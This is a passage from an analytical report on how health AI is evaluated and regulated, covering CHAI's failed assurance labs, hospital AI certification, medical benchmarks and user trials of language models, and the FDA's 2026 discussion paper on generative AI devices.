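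In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues pointed out that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively. They proposed that public and private bodies jointly set up a network of laboratories to test models against common standards. The plan came from leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and startups. According to its *Our goal*, CHAI intended to certify the laboratories and publish a report card for each model in a public registry. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories across the country.

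Supporters of shared laboratories made three main arguments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands* includes two of them, that shared laboratories would spread the cost of testing and that an independent tester would be less biased than a vendor. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* makes the third, that if every health system had to build its own laboratory, the smaller ones would fall behind because they lack the resources of large academic centers. It also rejects laboratories run by large AI developers on ethical grounds. Mayo Clinic helped found CHAI, so it was arguing for its own project, but Michigan's experience of checking its sepsis model supports the point about resources.

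Critics objected that CHAI was not independent enough. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the venture capital firm a16z argued that it would give large companies control over which products reached the market. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), told Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work "for the analysis of their competitors". Anderson replied that CHAI's 3,000 members included startups and small providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*. His reply does not really answer the objection, because it does not establish who chooses the test cases, who sets the pass mark or who can see a startup's software.

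A central laboratory also cannot show how a product will work in a particular hospital. Robert Califf, who led the FDA at the time and supported the laboratories, said that users need to validate AI "in the situation in which it's being used" (quoted in Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). The sepsis results support this, but a central test could still identify a bad product, as the comparison on veterans' photographs did.

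### How the laboratories fell through

In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be and who would pay, while Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes how the plan collapsed a few months later. Anderson now calls the plan a misstep. He says hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring the products they already had than in having products tested before they bought them. One wealthy hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

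In May 2025, CHAI certified one testing service, through which the company BeeKeeperAI offered to run developers' heart failure models on patient data from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. Its secure platform was meant to combine developers' private software with the hospitals' protected records. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* found that no models were being tested and none were waiting. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive explained that many startups had nothing ready to test, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves". Mount Sinai was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI required such interests to be disclosed, but this would not reassure a company whose product competed with one that Mount Sinai had backed.

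Under President Biden, HHS officials promoted the laboratories, and two officials sat on CHAI's board without a vote until July 2024. In October 2025, under President Trump, O'Neill and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote that HHS would not make taxpayers fund the laboratories or let CHAI or any other private group act as a regulator with implied government backing. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused CHAI of trying to build a "regulatory cartel", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. O'Neill later said that AI companies could deal with the government directly (*Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, Fierce Healthcare).

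Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after this attack, but CHAI had abandoned the laboratories months earlier, so a lack of customers seems a better explanation for that decision. In early 2026 the project closest to the original idea was a smaller one by the American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health to develop a laboratory for testing models that predict cardiovascular disease.

### Certifying hospitals instead of products

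CHAI moved on to helping hospitals manage the AI they use. In June 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, to develop guidance and a certification program (Joint Commission (2025)). The guidance followed in September and covered local validation and monitoring, among other subjects (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025)).

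The Joint Commission launched its certification for responsible AI use in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). It is voluntary and open to any US health care organization. The standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and staff training and transparency. The program does not certify individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, was the first to earn the certificate (Hughes, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, 2026).

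Certifying a product means testing what the software does, such as whether it catches 60% of sepsis cases at a given rate of false alarms, whereas certifying an organization means checking how it chooses, tests and monitors its software. Suppose two certified hospitals use the same sepsis model, and it works well at one and badly at the other. Both hospitals could deserve their certificates, as long as the second measures the problem and acts on it. A third hospital could not use either certificate to decide whether to buy the model. A certified product could also fail unnoticed in a hospital that never checks the product's results.

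The two are easy to confuse when a company that sells technology holds the certificate. In August 2026 URAC, another US accreditor, gave its first health AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes the standards as concerning AI governance, so the accreditation is not proof that a company's predictions are accurate. The American College of Radiology plans to accredit radiology facilities on how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

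Certifying organizations fits the evidence that model performance varies between hospitals and over time, but it leaves the hospital with most of the work. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that leaders of the Joint Commission say they designed the program for small rural clinics as well as large health systems. But even with a good monitoring policy, a small clinic would have too few cases to test a model well on its own.

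### What a shared test needs besides data

The symptom checker group had the expertise to design a test but no neutral owner to run it. CHAI offered to oversee testing, but critics did not accept it as neutral. The owner of a shared test needs to be independent enough that competitors will accept its choice of cases, and to have enough authority to publish a result that a company dislikes.

Money affects that independence. Two grants from Fondation Botnar helped the WHO and ITU focus group hold meetings and develop its software, according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. Such grants can start a test, but somebody has to pay for it every year, and the successor's evaluation group was still looking for donors in 2025. BeeKeeperAI planned to charge developers according to the data they needed, the time they took and the complexity of their model. CHAI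 let those developers decide whether to publish their results. If only companies with good results publish, buyers cannot tell a failed product from an untested one. Developers could still pay if they agreed to publication before seeing their scores.

The test also needs new cases, and the number depends on how developers take part. Symptom checker companies said they could not hand over their software, partly to protect their intellectual property and partly because their systems were too complex to move. The test would therefore have to send its cases to the companies' own computers, and the group concluded that it must treat every case as public once the first company had received it. Two rounds a year with 400 cases each, as in the earlier invented comparison, would require 800 new cases. The group's doctors wrote two sets while developing their tool, one with 24 cases and the other with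 35.

Finally, companies need a reason to take part. The topic group noted that companies have little interest in a public ranking unless they top it. European law already treated symptom checkers as medical devices, so a company with an approved product had less need for another standard and less freedom to adopt one. A regulator could give companies a reason to take part by accepting a result on the shared test as part of the evidence it requires, as the FDA did for arrhythmia detectors when it recognized EC57.

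## Language models, from exam questions to trials with users

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to reply to what people type. It can read a young woman's own description of sharp pain in her lower right abdomen, so nobody has to translate her symptoms into coded terms, as the symptom checker companies had to. But its reply is also free text, which is harder to score than a prediction.

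A sepsis model gives a number that can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis. A language model might answer the woman with one sentence telling her to go to an emergency department, or with six paragraphs that also explain appendicitis and ask whether she could be pregnant, and both could be good answers. If she asks again, the same model may write something different, because it generates text partly at random. Its advice also depends on what she mentions, so two people with the same illness can get different answers. A benchmark that tests each model once on a fixed question measures neither the variation between attempts nor the effect of the user.

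### MedQA and other exams

MedQA, for years the most widely used medical test for language models, avoids these difficulties by using multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question has one correct option, so a simple program can score the answers, and about 60% is a pass. By 2025 the best models scored about 99% (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *MedHELM*), so MedQA can no longer show which is better. Newer tests of medical knowledge have the same problem. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models, from small ones to some of the most capable, on eight benchmarks in late 2026. The top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100 on three knowledge tests, and the researchers dropped those tests from their ranking.

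High scores on public questions may also come from contamination, a form of data leakage in which a language model's training text contains the benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because most companies do not publish their training text. Keeping the questions private helps, and Bedi and colleagues withheld 14 of their datasets partly for this reason, but it does not always solve the problem. The developers of *InclusionMed* adapted the 312 diagnostic puzzles in its private test from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They removed the diagnosis from each question, but a model may have been trained on the original report, which includes the diagnosis.

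Even without contamination, an exam score may be a poor measure of clinical ability. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama3-8B, a small general-purpose model, with Med42-8B, a version of it with extra medical training. Med42-8B does better on MedQA, but on hospital records from MIMIC-III it was worse at predicting length of stay and no better at predicting death or readmission. For death in the hospital, its AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.854 for Llama3-8B and 0.960 for gradient boosting. The comparison with gradient boosting was uneven, because that model had trained on records from the same archive and the language models had not. Results from these small 2024 models are also weak evidence of what current ones can predict, and in CAREBench a larger language model later beat gradient boosting at predicting death. The comparison between Llama3-8B and Med42-8B is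 more useful, because extra medical training raised the exam score without improving the predictions.

### A score from physicians' criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test free-text answers to realistic health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. For these, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of the same kind. Each criterion describes something that a good answer should contain or a bad one might, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score for one conversation is

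score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

and the benchmark averages these scores over all the conversations.

In an invented conversation, a woman writes that her 68-year-old father had slurred speech and a weak right hand for 20 minutes this morning. He now feels fine and has a doctor's appointment next week, and she asks whether that is soon enough. It is not, because a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain can precede a stroke. Three models answer her:

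| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get him emergency care today | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains that this may have been a warning of a stroke | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether he takes blood thinners | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Says he can wait for his appointment | −8 | No | No | No |
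| Score | | 10 / 25 = 40% | 21 / 25 = 84% | 15 / 25 = 60% |

Answer B is the best. Answer C scores higher than answer A, even though A would get the father to a hospital and C might not. If C had also said that he could wait, it would have lost 8 points and fallen to 28%, so negative criteria prevent some bad rankings if the physicians anticipated the error. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Answer C could still pass this kind of threshold, because it depends on how many criteria an answer meets, not which ones.

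Averages can also hide unreliable behavior. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best models had doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower. The models were unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information.

By late 2026, HealthBench no longer distinguished between models. In *InclusionMed*, the eight models' scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points, although the models differed greatly in size and ability. OpenAI's successor benchmark, HealthBench Professional, is harder. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and OpenAI models. The scoring adjusts for length because longer answers can meet more criteria.

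*MDIA* (2026), which presents a rival diagnostic system, reports that physicians' answers scored 43.7% on this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% and its ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%. The physicians' low score may reflect the criteria more than their skill, since a doctor answering a colleague leaves out much that would earn points. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when the company that provides a benchmark sells models. The InclusionMed Collaboration's own run reduces that concern but does not remove it, because the grader was GPT-5.4 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score for clinical decision-making, 63.6.

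### Language models as graders

A single judgment by the grader can change a score a great deal. If answer A had said that a doctor should see the father "as soon as possible", the grader would have to decide whether that counts as telling the daughter to get emergency care today, and the decision would change the score by 40 points.

HealthBench's developers used GPT-4.1 as the grader and checked its verdicts against those of physicians. Bedi and colleagues did a similar check for MedHELM, which averages the ratings that three language models give each free-text answer. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.47 between the three models' ratings and clinicians' ratings, and averaged 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

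Bedi and colleagues conclude that the three models can stand in for clinicians, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore, which only compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, reached 0.44, also higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. On one of the two datasets, the models agreed with the clinicians less well than the clinicians agreed with one another. The clinicians' low agreement may be the more important finding. If two doctors often disagree about whether an answer is good, a grader that agrees with them as well as they agree with each other can still be wrong about many individual answers. Its average is useful only if its errors do not favor one kind of model.

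Some evidence suggests that such errors can exaggerate a benefit. In a 2025 study of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics, physicians who read the notes from patient visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. When GPT-4.1 rated visits from the study, the reduction was 22% (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, so GPT-4.1 may have rated notes more favorably when a related model had influenced them. It may also have detected errors that the physicians missed, and the comparison cannot distinguish these explanations.

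### MedHELM's range of tasks

HealthBench covers conversations, but much hospital work takes other forms. Bedi and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records and about 64% covered only licensing exams and diagnosis. They worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks in five categories: clinical decision support, writing clinical notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration. They then assembled 35 benchmarks, 13 of them with free-text answers.

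The nine models tested did best at communicating with patients, where average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at writing notes. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 for clinical decision support and from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Companies have since replaced these models, and scores from different benchmarks are not strictly comparable, since one may have harder questions. Hospitals still have a reason to check the results for the task they have in mind, because a model that writes good discharge instructions may be poor at calculating a dose or assigning billing codes. The tested models did badly at both.

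The 121 tasks cover a wide range, but 15 of the 22 groups they fall into have only one benchmark. A hospital interested in one of those 15 groups therefore depends on a single dataset, with any errors or local practices it contains.

### Agents that work in the record

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to search a patient's record or order a test, and chooses its next step based on the result. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to score the whole sequence of steps. The score would reflect whether each action makes sense at that point and whether the agent avoids needless tests and costs, as well as unsafe steps such as prescribing without checking for contraindications. Since good doctors can take different routes to the same diagnosis, they propose that expert panels define a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct sequence.

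PhysicianBench, from 2026, does part of this. It has 100 cases from 21 specialties in a simulated record system. In each one, a doctor's instruction sets the agent a job, and the agent has to find the information, decide what to do, enter the orders and document its work. The test has 670 checkpoints, some of which a program verifies in the record, and a case counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint in it. CHI-Bench applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to 75 administrative cases from US health care, such as requests for an insurer's permission to treat. *InclusionMed* gives results for current models on both, along with HealthBench Professional:

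| Model | Clinical decision-making (HealthBench Professional) | Safety and ethics (HealthBench Professional) | PhysicianBench cases completed | CHI-Bench cases completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 46% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 61% | 22.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 62% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 59% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 55% | 21.3% |

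GPT-6 Astra gave the best written answers of the five but completed the fewest cases on both agent tests. Each model attempted each of the 100 PhysicianBench cases once, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck, but the 16-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably is not. The CHI-Bench results are harder to interpret because models from different companies ran inside different agent programs, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

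The all-or-nothing rule explains why the completion rates are so low. Ten leading models failed only 912 of their 6,700 checkpoints on PhysicianBench, or 13.6%, but they completed only about half of the cases because a case has nearly seven checkpoints on average. The rule reflects what a patient needs better than partial credit does, since an agent that chooses the right drug but fails to enter the order has not treated the patient. Carrying out actions had the highest failure rate of the four kinds of checkpoint, with a median of 17.4%. None of the four specifically covers unnecessary tests, so an agent that orders three unneeded scans might still pass.

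### The same case told differently

A test with one version of each case cannot show whether a model responds to the illness or to how it is described. Researchers can check this by changing only details that should not matter. One team did this with ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the team presented each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time in emergencies, including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

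In the altered versions, the patient's race, gender and access to care usually made no difference to the advice, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. But the product tended to suggest less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned friends or relatives who did. Real patients often do this, so the weakness matters more than a failure on an artificial trick question would. The product was also less likely to refer suicidal users to a crisis line if they described a specific plan, when it should have been more likely to.

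When information is left out, models can take another shortcut by answering without asking for it. *InclusionMed* used the HealthBench Professional criteria to assess eight abilities, and gathering and clarifying information was the weakest for seven of the ten leading models. If a model does not ask when and how quickly a headache began, as a doctor would, the patient has to know that these details matter.

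### Ten scenarios, with and without a user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people supply the information. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. Because the scenarios were new, they could not have been in any model's training data.

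The team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

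| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of successfully naming conditions were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a language model, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Having the model was therefore, if anything, a disadvantage, even though it could name a relevant condition 95% of the time.

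The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with more than 90% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also responded inconsistently. When two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one reply correctly advised emergency care and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

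More was lost when users chose among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests why. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, whereas the laypeople rated them all favorably.

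The gap between 95% and 35% probably overstates the effect of the user. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model answering alone could gain by naming more conditions than the participants, who averaged only 1.3. This does not affect the comparison with the control group, which was scored the same way. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones contain more medical knowledge, but missing knowledge was not the main problem in this study. A newer model would help most if it asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation.

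No existing benchmark would have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80% on them while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a common way of building conversational benchmarks. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios. None of the benchmarks in the final selection of *InclusionMed* was designed mainly for patients and the public, so its ranking gives no guidance on this use.

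### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

A clinician might use a language model better than a layperson can. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. It reads the patient's record in the background while a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship, fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read it before continuing but need not follow it.

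The study by Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits, with the tool switched on for about half of the clinicians. Physicians who later read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool, as well as fewer treatment errors. When staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

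Three people from Penda who worked on that study then joined outside researchers to run a randomized trial at 16 of the company's clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favored the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures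 and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

The written record improved much more clearly. When reviewers assessed 2,000 visits, the odds that they found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes were about 1.7 times as high for officers who had the tool. Experts considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only about one in five. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Some of the tool's benefit may therefore have been lost before it reached patients, much as it was in the British study.

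Some patients may still have benefited greatly. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child who may need surgery and whom she would otherwise have sent home. A trial with a failure rate of 2% can miss a large but rare benefit or harm.

### Better notes without better care

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a less comfortable explanation for notes that improve while outcomes do not. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient. For 491 patients, that physician later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The team also tested patients for malaria, urinary infection and anemia,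 so identifying these conditions did not depend on anyone's opinion.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory results supported their assessment. The revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative but added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect significantly more disease. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

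Notes leave out whatever the health worker failed to notice or write down, so neither a reviewer nor a model that has only the notes can take it into account. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but most of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians' remained. This finding weakens the evidence from Penda's notes, because the reviewers there had not examined the patients. It also applies to benchmarks that grade text, including HealthBench, where the grader can check whether an answer suits the conversation, but the conversation may leave out the most important symptom.

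The study took place in only two clinics, the health workers knew that they were not really treating anyone, and many of the patients were sicker than those they would normally manage. Like the Penda trial, it used early 2025 technology, and trials with newer models are still small. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (October 2026) described a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The hospital study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Having no stops in 98 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean thousands of dangerous conversations among a hundred thousand patients.

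### The case for benchmarks

People who build benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that trials cannot replace benchmarks. Controlled tests are cheap. Bedi and colleagues estimated that running all of MedHELM cost about $800 to $1,800 per model, and grading accounted for most of the cost for the cheaper models. Developers can also repeat the test after every update. The Penda trial finished enrolling in July 2025, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026, by which time OpenAI had released several better models. Agweyu and colleagues say that their result is specific to one version.

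The argument for benchmarks is strongest for rare dangers. If an emergency occurs in one of every 5,000 primary care visits, the 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group would include about one such case. The trial's researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A benchmark can include 100 such emergencies and present each in several versions, as the test of ChatGPT Health did on a smaller scale. If a change to the model makes it miss one kind of emergency, a benchmark is the only realistic way to find out before patients are harmed.

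This reply is a good argument against running a large clinical trial for every version, but a much weaker one against testing with users. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or a little over £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. The scenarios, reference answers and scoring were all fixed, so the study was close to a benchmark in which people do the typing. Writing the scenarios and running the study cost more than the payments, but a developer could reuse the scenarios until they became public and needed replacing. The FDA's 2026 proposal to follow benchmarking with clinical confirmation leaves room for such a test between the two. A company could run the automatic tests on every update and repeat the user test whenever a new version changes how the model asks questions or gives advice.

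## How the US regulator uses tests and its 2026 benchmarking proposal

US companies can sell some health software without showing the FDA any test results, because the law does not treat it as a medical device. For other health software, the FDA judges evidence that each company supplies. Shared tests, such as the heart recordings in EC57, have played only a small part. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on giving benchmarks a much larger part in the review of devices built on generative AI.

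### Which software counts as a device

AI is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Software for scheduling or billing usually is not a device. One product can contain both kinds of function. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes is probably not a device, but if it also suggests a diagnosis, the FDA could regulate that part.

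In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that gives recommendations to health care professionals, lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, and does not analyze medical images or signals. A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and shows the evidence behind the warning could qualify. Retinal software and arrhythmia detectors do not qualify, because they analyze images or signals. A symptom checker for the public does not qualify either, because its users are not professionals.

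### Equivalence without a common test

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

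A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can ask for De Novo authorization, in which the FDA creates a category for the device and sets special controls. Other companies can use that device as the predicate for later products, as the makers of eye-screening software did after IDx-DR. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which a company has to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on equivalence to another product.

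In all three routes, the applicant, or sponsor, supplies the performance data. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* gives the example of Aorta-CAD, which marks suspicious areas on images. Its sponsor reported a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 89.6% on 5,000 images. According to the guide, the FDA expects such a test set to be large, representative and separate from the training data. The FDA does not expect later applicants to use the same 5,000 images, and the sponsor has no duty to share them.

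Two products can have the same sensitivity on different test sets even when one is worse at detecting subtle disease. Suppose a predicate detects all obvious cases of a disease and 85% of subtle ones. If 60% of the diseased patients in its test set have subtle signs, its sensitivity is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 100% = 91%. A newer product detects all obvious cases but only 80% of subtle ones. If 45% of the diseased patients in its test set have subtle signs, its sensitivity is 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 100% = 91% as well. On the predicate's test set, the newer product's sensitivity would have been 88%.

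Small losses in sensitivity can also add up. If each product were 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and the FDA accepted each difference, the fifth successor would be 10 points less sensitive than the first device. Reviewers can ask for more data when they suspect this, and they see details that the public does not. But they cannot calculate how two products compare on the same patients unless someone has tested both on those patients.

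Better public summaries would at least help buyers see how the test sets differ. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes a sample 510(k) summary with a model card, which is a short, standard description of a model.

### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

Lunde (2026) looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. He took the devices from the FDA's list and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, then searched a US trial registry and a database of medical papers. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results. Three devices (0.2%) had been tested on patient-centered outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

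These counts do not show that the other 1,323 devices had no accuracy testing. A company can measure sensitivity on stored images and submit the results to the FDA without registering a trial, because the study does not affect any patient's care. The search may also have missed trials registered under a product's earlier name; IDx-DR's maker, for example, has changed its own name since 2018. Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, so few that the figure probably includes only papers connected with the registered trials. The older review of 130 devices, most of which were not evaluated at more than one site, is more direct evidence about the quality of accuracy tests.

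Not every device needs a trial on deaths or readmissions. For software that outlines an organ before radiotherapy, the most important question may be how closely its outlines match those of experts. Lunde's finding matters more for products meant to change a doctor's decision, since a correct alert helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. He blames the shortage of trials partly on the reliance on predicates, which gives a company little reason to pay for a trial that its competitor did not need.

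### What the FDA published in August 2026

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper, on August 18, 2026, and requested comments by October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing policy changes or telling companies what evidence to submit, and it leaves open whether the ideas fit within its existing legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in its alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

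Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) is the fullest public account of the 30-page text. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to device companies and argues for several of the ideas it describes, which are reasons to discount its enthusiasm. The law firms' summaries agree with its account on the main points.

The FDA starts from the difficulty of testing a program that accepts anything a person might type. A company can test a retinal program on a representative sample of photographs, because the program takes only photographs and returns one of a few results. The possible inputs to an open-ended program cannot be listed in this way, and the program may answer the same question differently at different times. Medical schools and licensing boards face a similar problem, since they cannot examine a doctor on every patient the doctor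 will meet. They test a range of abilities and then watch the doctor work under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" assessment of devices.

### A grid for risk

The amount of testing would depend on a device's place on a grid with two axes. The first axis is what the software does. At the lowest level, it only gives information, such as a heart disease risk score. At the next, it gives information that directs an action, such as advice to go to an emergency department. At the third level, it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest, it acts alone. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

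Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low in risk, while advice on chest pain or on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software takes no action itself. Full autonomy does not always mean the highest risk. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke.

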